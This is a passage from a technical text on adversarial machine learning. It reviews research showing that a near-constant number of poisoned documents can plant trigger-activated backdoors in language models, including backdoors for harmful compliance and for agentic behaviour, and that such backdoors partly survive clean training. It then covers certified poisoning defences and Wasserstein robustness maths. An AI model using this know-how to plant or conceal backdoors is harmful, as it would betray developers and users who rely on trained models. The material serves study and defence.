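Stating the attacker's limit as a fraction of the training data makes very large training sets seem hard to poison. Earlier work on language models assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, which would be 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion.

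Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Larger models got more clean text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

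The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

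Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, they planted a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German. At every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. The learning rate mattered much more. On the smallest dataset, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

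### Why this doesn't contradict the classical limit

The classical limit applies to a model's error over all test data. A backdoor hardly affects that error, because its trigger almost never occurs in ordinary inputs.

The argument with two rules even suggests that backdoors should need little poisoned data. Let $v$ be text that contains the trigger, so that $\varepsilon$ is the probability of such text in clean data. If one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, about one poisoned document in a billion is enough to leave the learner undecided about how to respond to it. Only clean documents that contain the trigger provide evidence against the backdoor, however much other clean text there is.

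This explains why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough, but not every learner behaves that way. In the Gaussian backdoor example, ten times more clean data would have made the classifier's weight on the trigger about ten times smaller. The language models evidently didn't average their training data as that classifier did.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the usual amount of text, and at each size the attack was about as effective with either amount.

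### Do planted behaviours last?

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they mixed the poison into the data. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

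They also fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 examples reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no such examples.

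The main experiments used simple backdoors and models far smaller than the best current ones, and they stopped at the end of pretraining. They therefore don't show whether 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour that survives in a finished assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out computer commands. The planted behaviour survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, it appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest.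 The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tasks, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the planted behaviour.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't show that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the share of poisoned documents rose with their number, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

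The evidence on model size is mixed too. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company, clean post-training generally left less of it in larger models. The two experiments differed in the planted behaviour and the training data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Damage to overall quality

For general damage, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones trained in the same way. They measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it approximately followed a power law in the poisoned fraction:

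$$\Delta \approx C\,\eta^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

This was surprising because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. Suppose the loss depends smoothly on the model's parameters and clean training has reached its minimum. A small amount of poison then moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\eta$. The loss is flat to first order at a minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the damage.

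Halder and colleagues showed how a smaller exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but without the limit, poison can have more influence. The best compromise depends on $\eta$, so the argument based on smoothness fails.

A linear regression model of this kind has an exact solution. Its data have a heavy tail, in which the probability of a value above $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. The damage scales as a power of the amount of poisoned data. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and $2-2/q$ when data are plentiful. For $q = 2$, these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so a hundredfold reduction in poisoned data would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

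The theory gives developers a reason to remove even small amounts of bad data. But the exact solution covers only the regression model, so the theory's application to language models is still a hypothesis.

### Guarantees from removing outliers

All these experiments measured particular attacks, whereas a certificate has to cover every attack within the budget.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived one for developers who discard outliers and then train a classifier. The attacker sees $n$ clean examples and adds $\eta n$ poisoned ones. The developer discards every example outside an acceptable region $F$, for instance because it is too far from the centre of its class. The average loss of the resulting model on the clean examples is then at most about

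$$\min_\theta\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) + \eta\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on the clean data. The second is the most the poison can add, which happens when every poisoned example is at the worst point in $F$. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't exceed the value in brackets for any $\theta$. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data can't exceed that value either.

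To calculate the bound, an algorithm repeatedly finds the point in $F$ where the current model has the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce it. These points also form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

The guarantee relies on two approximations. The dataset must be large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and the filter must not remove clean examples that matter much to the model. The loss must also be convex (with no separate local minima where training could get stuck), which excludes deep networks.

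The results depended heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even when the attacker added 30% extra data, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the actual error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% extra data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classification, which gave the attacker far more ways to do damage with points the filter would accept.

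A real developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, an attacker who added 30% extra data could move the estimated centres, and with them the acceptable region, raising the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. With 5% extra data or less, they could still certify that the digit and dog–fish classifiers were safe. A follow-up study, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), found that a small fraction of poisoned data is often enough to attack a classifier.

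Calculating the certificate also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on trusted datasets but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown origin. The certificate limits only the average loss, so it can't rule out an error on one chosen input, like the errors Shafahi and colleagues caused with clean-label poison.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead certified individual predictions. Their method works with any kind of classifier, including deep networks:

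1. Split the training set into $k$ parts that don't overlap. A fixed rule assigns each example using only the example itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Give a test input to all $k$ classifiers and return the class with the most votes.

An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. The prediction therefore can't change until the number of insertions and deletions is at least half the lead.

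For example, suppose that 250 classifiers vote 180 to 70. Inserting or deleting 55 training examples could at most tie the vote at 125 each. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the guarantee is 55 insertions or deletions if the order favours the original winner and 54 if it doesn't. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers 27 altered examples either way.

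The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like and however much the attacker knows. It also covers test inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. Each classifier's training has to be repeatable, because otherwise a change in one part of the data could affect classifiers trained on the other parts, or chance alone could change a vote. Levine and Feizi therefore fixed the random seeds and sorted the examples in each part.

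Unlike the outlier certificate, this one doesn't require clean data. If training on the poisoned set produces a vote of 180 to 70, then training on any dataset within 54 changes of it produces the same answer, including the original clean one if the attacker made no more than 54 changes. As with randomized smoothing, the certified answer can still be wrong.

The main cost is accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. In the results by Levine and Feizi, the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of all test images were both correctly classified and certified:

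| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

Undefended networks reach about 95% accuracy or more on CIFAR-10, so tolerating nine changes in a training set of 50,000 images lowered accuracy by around 25 percentage points. Most votes on this dataset were also much closer than 180 to 70, because each of the 250 classifiers trained on about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time.

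The defence loses far less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the same idea by training the classifiers on larger sets that overlap. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, then no defence with $N$ training examples can withstand much more than $N/n$ poisoned ones. Splitting the data into $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to learn from, comes within a constant factor of this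 limit. If the conjecture is true, there is little room to improve on this defence, and the best way to increase certified robustness is to find learners that need less data.

The conjecture also suggests that more clean data should help a defender who splits the data and votes, because it allows more parts of the same size. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit for ordinary training. But splitting would leave each language model with far less training data. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 parts, even if the models trained on them all vote the same way. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts would leave 520 million in each, less than a tenth of what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest training run.

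## Shifting the test distribution within a Wasserstein ball

The distribution-shifting attacker replaces the test distribution $P$ with another distribution $Q$, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Wasserstein distance between them.

### Couplings and the distance $W_p$

A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z, z')$ in which $z$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $z'$ on its own has distribution $Q$. It amounts to a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$, since $\pi$ gives the amount of probability to move from each $z$ to each $z'$. If $d(z,z')$ is the distance between two points, the Wasserstein distance of order $p \ge 1$ is

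$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In the limiting case $W_\infty$, the cost of a plan is the largest distance it moves any probability, and not an average.

For example, suppose $P$ puts probability 0.5 on the number 0 and 0.5 on the number 10, while $Q$ puts 0.5 on 1, 0.4 on 10 and 0.1 on 15. The cheapest plan is:

| | to 1 | to 10 | to 15 |
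|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| from 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The rows add up to $P$ and the columns to $Q$. Half of the probability moves 1 unit, a tenth moves 5 units and the rest stays where it is, so

$$W_1 = 0.5\times 1 + 0.1\times 5 = 1, \qquad W_2 = \sqrt{0.5\times 1^2 + 0.1\times 5^2} = 1.73, \qquad W_\infty = 5.$$

An inefficient plan could spread the probability at 0 and at 10 over all three destinations in proportion to $Q$, for an average distance of 5.5. A higher $p$ gives long moves more weight, so $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises. In this example, $Q$ is within distance 2 of $P$ under $W_1$ and $W_2$, but not under $W_\infty$.

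In classification each point is a pair $z = (x, y)$, and most work assumes that the attacker can change the input but not the label. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build this assumption into the distance:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The last term is zero if the labels agree and infinite if they differ, so any plan that moves probability from one label to another has infinite cost. Each class therefore makes up the same share of $Q$ as of $P$ for every $Q$ in a ball of finite radius. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same device can confine the attacker to one small region of an image, by assigning infinite cost to any change outside it.

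### Worst-case risk over the ball

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. The attacker picks the one on which the model does worst, so the model's worst-case risk is

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the value the attacker can approach if no single $Q$ reaches it. The worst-case risk is at least the standard risk, because $P$ itself is in the ball. The maximum is outside the expectation, not inside it as in the adversarial risk.

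Developers rarely know $P$, so in practice they centre the ball on the training set and give each of the $n$ examples probability $1/n$. The radius then has to cover sampling error as well as the attack. If $P$ is within distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set, a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ around the training set contains every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of $P$, by the triangle inequality.

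### Kullback–Leibler balls and pixel movement

Statisticians often compare a distribution $Q$ with a reference distribution $P$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to a point. This divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to points that $P$ can't produce. Kuhn and colleagues explain that every distribution in a KL ball around $P$ is therefore limited to the points that $P$ can produce. A KL ball around a training set contains only reweighted versions of the same examples, and no radius is large enough to include a new image, even one that differs from a training image in a single pixel.

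The KL divergence also ignores how far probability moves. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* gives an example with three versions of a photograph: the true image, a copy that has lost some contrast, and one too dark to show much detail. It compares only the number of pixels at each grey level. Measured from the low-contrast copy, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball centred on the low-contrast copy that contains the true image also contains the dark one. Under $W_1$ the true image is closer, at a distance of 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

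KL balls are still useful for statistical error, which comes from having a finite sample. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a Wasserstein distance for adversarial noise with a KL divergence for statistical error.

A different line of work applies the Wasserstein distance to the pixels of a single image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats an image as a distribution of brightness over its pixels and limits how much brightness the attacker can move and how far. Moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel gives a distance of about 1, although it is a large change in the usual norms.

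Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3% with changes inside a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1. Their attacker still perturbs images at test time, with a separate budget for each image, but they measure the change in a new way. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) later corrected flaws in their definition.

### The dual formula and the price of movement

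Searching through every distribution in a ball looks impossible. A dual formula replaces it with a search for one number, $\gamma$, and a separate search around each point:

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\theta) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\, d(z,z_0)^p\big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the penalty for moving a test point, per unit of $d^p$. If the attacker could move a point any distance from $z_0$ subject to this penalty, they would choose the destination where the loss minus the penalty is highest, and $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is that highest value.

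It is easy to prove that no attacker can exceed the value on the right. Take any $Q$ in the ball and the cheapest plan $\pi$ for turning $P$ into $Q$, which has an average $d^p$ of at most $\varepsilon^p$. Subtracting the payment and adding it back gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\, d(z,z_0)^p\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z,z_0)^p\big] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(z_0)] + \gamma\varepsilon^p.$$

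Every penalty per unit of movement therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. It is harder to show that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves this for every finite $p\ge 1$ and any reference distribution, under mild conditions on the loss. When the budget limits the attacker, the lowest bound comes from the penalty at which an attacker with no budget limit would choose a total movement of exactly $\varepsilon^p$. A larger budget corresponds to a lower penalty.

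The same paper also describes the worst distribution when the reference is a dataset. If a worst distribution exists, there is one that moves each example to a single new position, except that it may split one example between two positions. The split lets the attacker use the budget exactly.

### Why the $W_\infty$ attacker is the pointwise attacker

The test-time attacker from the earlier sections, also called the pointwise attacker, moves each input to the worst point in its own $\varepsilon$-ball. Let $\hat Q$ be the distribution of the moved inputs. Pairing each input with its moved version gives a transport plan in which no input moves more than $\varepsilon$, so $W_\infty(P,\hat Q)\le\varepsilon$ and the shifting attacker could also have chosen $\hat Q$.

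The argument also works in reverse. If $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$, some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any input more than $\varepsilon$. No input can then end up with a higher loss than the worst point in its ball. The two attackers can therefore do exactly the same harm:

$$R_{\varepsilon,\infty}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

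Staib and Jegelka proved this equality in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. The equality makes ordinary adversarial training a special case of distributionally robust optimization. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses this link to design new training methods.

For finite $p$, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ still allows every pointwise attack, because if no input moves more than $\varepsilon$, the average of $d^p$ can't exceed $\varepsilon^p$. It also lets the attacker leave most inputs unchanged and move the others much farther. An attacker who moves only a fraction $f$ of the inputs can move each one a distance of $\varepsilon/f^{1/p}$. With 1% of inputs, that is $10\varepsilon$ under $W_2$ and $100\varepsilon$ under $W_1$.

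Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain the advantage in terms of images. An attacker can make a small change to an image near the decision boundary, which leaves room for larger changes to images that are harder to get misclassified. The value of $p$ controls how freely the attacker can divide the perturbation among images, while the norm controls how freely it can be divided among the pixels of one image. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that raising $p$ at a fixed radius never increases the worst-case risk.

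This freedom also weakens the usual argument that a small budget keeps labels correct, because under $W_1$ or $W_2$ a few inputs can be moved far into another class while keeping their old labels.

### The Gaussian example at $W_2$ radius 0.5

In the two-class Gaussian example, the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$, and a test point's signed distance to the boundary is $m = 2+u$, where $u$ is standard normal. Under the 0-1 loss, the attacker gains 1 by moving a correctly classified point to the boundary. The attacker gains nothing by moving it farther, or by moving a point that the classifier already gets wrong.

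At price $\gamma$ under $W_2$, moving a point to the boundary costs $\gamma m^2$. This is worthwhile only if $\gamma m^2 < 1$, which means that $m$ is less than $t = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The attacker therefore moves every correctly classified point within distance $t$ of the boundary and leaves the rest alone. At radius 0.5 the average squared movement must equal $0.5^2$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^t m^2\, e^{-(m-2)^2/2}\,dm = 0.25.$$

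The solution is $t \approx 1.43$, at a price of $\gamma \approx 0.49$. All points with $m$ below $t$ are now errors, so the worst-case error is

$$\Phi(t-2) = 28.3\%.$$

A pointwise attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ raises the error to only 6.7%, by flipping 4.4% of inputs. Moving those inputs only to the boundary would use less than 2% of the $W_2$ attacker's squared-distance budget. The $W_2$ attacker uses its whole budget to flip the 26.0% of inputs that need to move the least. To raise the error to 50%, the $W_2$ attacker needs a radius of about 0.95, while the pointwise attacker needs 2.

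Mehrabi and colleagues give a closed-form formula for this error, but it gives about 38% for these values. The formula uses $\gamma$ in one term and $\gamma/2$ in another. When both terms use the same value, it also gives 28.3%.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) describes the attacker's strategy under $W_1$ on a finite dataset as a simple greedy algorithm. The attacker moves correctly classified examples to the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 examples right, the nearest is 2 units from the boundary, and the radius is 0.01. The attacker can move the examples by an average of 0.01 units, or 1 unit in total, which is enough to move half of the nearest example's probability to the boundary. The worst-case error is then 0.5%, whereas a pointwise attacker with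 $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can't cause any errors.

For budgets this small, the attack raises the error by $\varepsilon/\eta$, where the margin $\eta$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. The most robust classifier is therefore the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the dataset. Under the pointwise threat model, by contrast, increasing the margin beyond $\varepsilon$ doesn't lower the adversarial risk. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a classifier with a margin of 0.02 has the same risk as one with a margin of 2.

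For larger budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the worst-case error depends on the average margin of the most vulnerable inputs. In the Gaussian example, a $W_1$ radius of 0.5 gives an error of 44.3%. The 44.3% of inputs with the smallest margins are on average 1.13 units from being misclassified, counting inputs that are already misclassified as 0, and $0.443\times 1.13 = 0.5$, which is the radius. To lower the worst-case error, a developer has to move this whole group away from the boundary.

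### Linear regression

In linear regression, the model predicts a number $y$ by $x^\top\theta$, and the loss is the square of the residual $r = y - x^\top\theta$. The attacker changes $x$, with Euclidean distance as the cost. Mehrabi and colleagues used the dual to show that the worst-case risk under $W_2$ is

$$R_{\varepsilon,2}(\theta) = \Big(\sqrt{R(\theta)} + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

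With a standard risk of $R(\theta) = 1$, $\|\theta\|_2 = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $(1+1)^2 = 4.0$.

The attacker reaches this value by moving each input in proportion to its residual $r$, a distance of $0.5|r|$ in the direction that makes the error worse. Since $\|\theta\|_2 = 2$, the residual changes by $|r|$, so every residual doubles and the average loss quadruples. The penalty coefficient that matches this budget is $\gamma = 8$. It has to be above $\|\theta\|_2^2 = 4$, because with a smaller coefficient the squared loss from a long move grows faster than the penalty, and the attacker would keep moving inputs farther without limit.

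A pointwise attacker instead moves every input by 0.5, which adds 1 to each $|r|$. If the residuals are Gaussian, the average of $|r|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, and the adversarial risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|r|+1)^2\big] = 1 + 2\times 0.80 + 1 = 3.6.$$

If all residuals had the same size, the two attackers would both reach 4.0.

### Why the gap depends on the loss

The $W_2$ attacker did about four times as much damage as the pointwise attacker in classification, but only 11% more in regression. The table compares these results with $W_1$ and with regression under the absolute loss $|r|$, all at radius 0.5:

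| Loss | Standard risk | Pointwise ($W_\infty$) | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, Gaussian classes | 2.3% | 6.7% | 28.3% | 44.3% |
| Squared loss, regression | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | infinite |
| Absolute loss, regression | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

How much the attacker gains from choosing which inputs to move depends on how much the loss added per unit of movement varies between inputs. Under the 0-1 loss it varies enormously, because a short move flips the prediction for an input near the boundary but not for one farther away, so the attacker gains a lot from the choice. Under the absolute loss, each unit of movement adds $\|\theta\|_2 = 2$ to the loss whichever input the attacker moves, so the attacker gains nothing from the choice. More generally, Chu explains that if the loss never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case risk exceeds the standard risk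 by at most $L\varepsilon$ for every $p$.

The squared loss is in between under $W_2$. Every input offers some return, but inputs with large residuals offer more. Under $W_1$ the attacker can do unlimited damage by concentrating the budget on ever fewer inputs. If they move a fraction $f$ of the inputs by $\varepsilon/f$ each, those inputs have squared residuals of roughly $(\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2/f)^2$. Their contribution to the average loss is about

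$$f\times\frac{\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2}{f^2} = \frac{\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2}{f},$$

which grows without limit as $f$ shrinks. Chu proves a general version of this result. For the loss $|r|^\alpha$, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius if $p$ is less than $\alpha$, and finite otherwise. A developer who uses the squared loss therefore needs $p$ to be at least 2 for the problem to make sense, unless there is some other limit on the inputs, such as a valid range for pixel values.

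### Small budgets as a gradient penalty

Deep networks rarely have exact formulas like the one for regression. If the loss is smooth and $\varepsilon$ is small, there is a good approximation:

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\theta) \approx R(\theta) + \varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)\|_*^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1.$$

As in the fast gradient sign method, moving an input by a small distance $a$ can raise the loss by about $a\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The attacker must divide a total budget among the inputs, and Hölder's inequality gives the best division.

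For $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the extra term is $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm, because every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$. For $p=2$, the extra term is $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square gradient norm, because the best attack moves each input in proportion to its gradient norm. Bai and colleagues give the attack for other values of $p$ and show that the attack reduces to the fast gradient sign method for $W_\infty$ with the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

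By this formula, when shifts are small, minimising the worst-case risk is approximately the same as minimising the standard risk plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A model is therefore more robust to small shifts if its loss changes slowly around the data.

The approximation can be too low for larger budgets. In the regression example, the gradient norm is $2|r|\|\theta\|_2$, with a root mean square of 4, so the approximation is $1+4\varepsilon$. It gives 1.20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, where the exact value is 1.21, and 3.0 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the exact value is 4.0. Chu therefore warns that the approximation is not an upper bound, so it can't serve as a certificate.

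A first-order approximation fails completely for the 0-1 loss, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it doesn't exist. In the Gaussian example, correctly classified points have a density of about $c = 0.054$ near the boundary. Moving all of those within distance $t$ across the boundary requires an average squared distance of about $ct^3/3$, so the largest possible $t$ and the number of new errors grow roughly as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, much faster than linearly when $\varepsilon$ is small. At a radius of 0.01, the $W_2$ attacker raises the error by 1.04 percentage points, while the pointwise attacker raises it by 0.05.

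### Trade-offs between standard and worst-case risk

Mehrabi and colleagues asked whether a single model can minimise both standard risk and worst-case risk. They assumed unlimited training data and computing power, so any trade-off would come from the problem itself. For each weight $\lambda\ge 0$, they minimised $\lambda R(\theta) + R_{\varepsilon,2}(\theta)$ over $\theta$. As $\lambda$ varies, the resulting models trace out the best combinations of the two risks.

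Linear regression involves a trade-off between standard risk and worst-case risk. The worst-case risk contains the term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$, so a robust model has smaller coefficients than the most accurate one. The solution has the same form as in ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Suppose that $y = x^\top\theta_0 + w$, where the noise $w$ and the independent features all have variance 1, $\|\theta_0\|_2 = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The true coefficients $\theta_0$ give a standard risk of 1.0 and a worst-case risk of 4.0. The most robust model has coefficients $0.71\,\theta_0$, which raises the standard risk to 1.33 and lowers the worst-case risk to 3.48. The trade-off becomes more severe as $\varepsilon$ increases.

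For linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, there is no trade-off between clean and worst-case error if the noise has the same variance in every direction and perturbations are measured in Euclidean distance. The signed distance from a test point to the boundary then has variance 1 for every linear classifier, and its mean is $\mu^\top\theta/\|\theta\|_2$. Raising the mean lowers the clean error and forces the attacker to move points farther. Setting $\theta = \mu$ maximises the mean, so it minimises both risks. In the two-class example, no linear classifier has a worst-case error below 28.3% at $W_2$ radius 0.5.

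The trade-off returns if the attacker pays for the largest change to any coordinate, as with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the earlier version of the example, $\mu$ had one coordinate of 1.6 and 900 of 0.04. At a $W_2$ radius of 0.05 with this cost, the two classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all coordinates | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| Uses only the large coordinate | 5.5% | 10.7% |

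The pointwise attacker with the same budget produced errors of 14.5% and 6.1%, so here too the shifting attacker caused higher error in both classifiers.

Mehrabi and colleagues also studied a simple nonlinear model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. They trained it to fit a random quadratic function of ten variables. As they increased its width from 250 to 1,000 units, both risks fell, but the trade-off between them didn't shrink. They calculated the worst-case risk with the gradient approximation, so this result applies only to small budgets.

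## Training against Wasserstein shifts, and how well the ball matches real shifts

Without an exact formula for a deep network's worst-case risk, a developer can't minimise it directly. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the developer chooses a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of the attacker's movement instead of fixing the radius in advance. The penalty then determines the radius.

### Training at a fixed price

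At a given price, the dual formula assigns each training example a penalised loss $\phi_\gamma$, the highest loss the attacker can reach after paying for the move. Sinha and colleagues minimise the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training set, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training example $(x_0, y)$.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Starting from $x_0$, use gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2$ to find a perturbed input $\hat x$.
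3. Hold $\hat x$ fixed and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $\ell(\theta;\hat x,y)$.
4. Draw the next example.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps each input within its $\varepsilon$-ball. This method sets no fixed limit, but its penalty grows with distance until moving the input farther would add more penalty than loss. Inputs where the loss is steep therefore move farther than the rest. With 15 ascent steps per example, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

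The regression example with $\|\theta\|_2=2$ and $\gamma=8$ shows the second step at work. Take an input with a residual of 1. Moving it a distance $a$ in the worst direction raises the residual to $1+2a$, so the attacker maximises

$$(1+2a)^2-8a^2.$$

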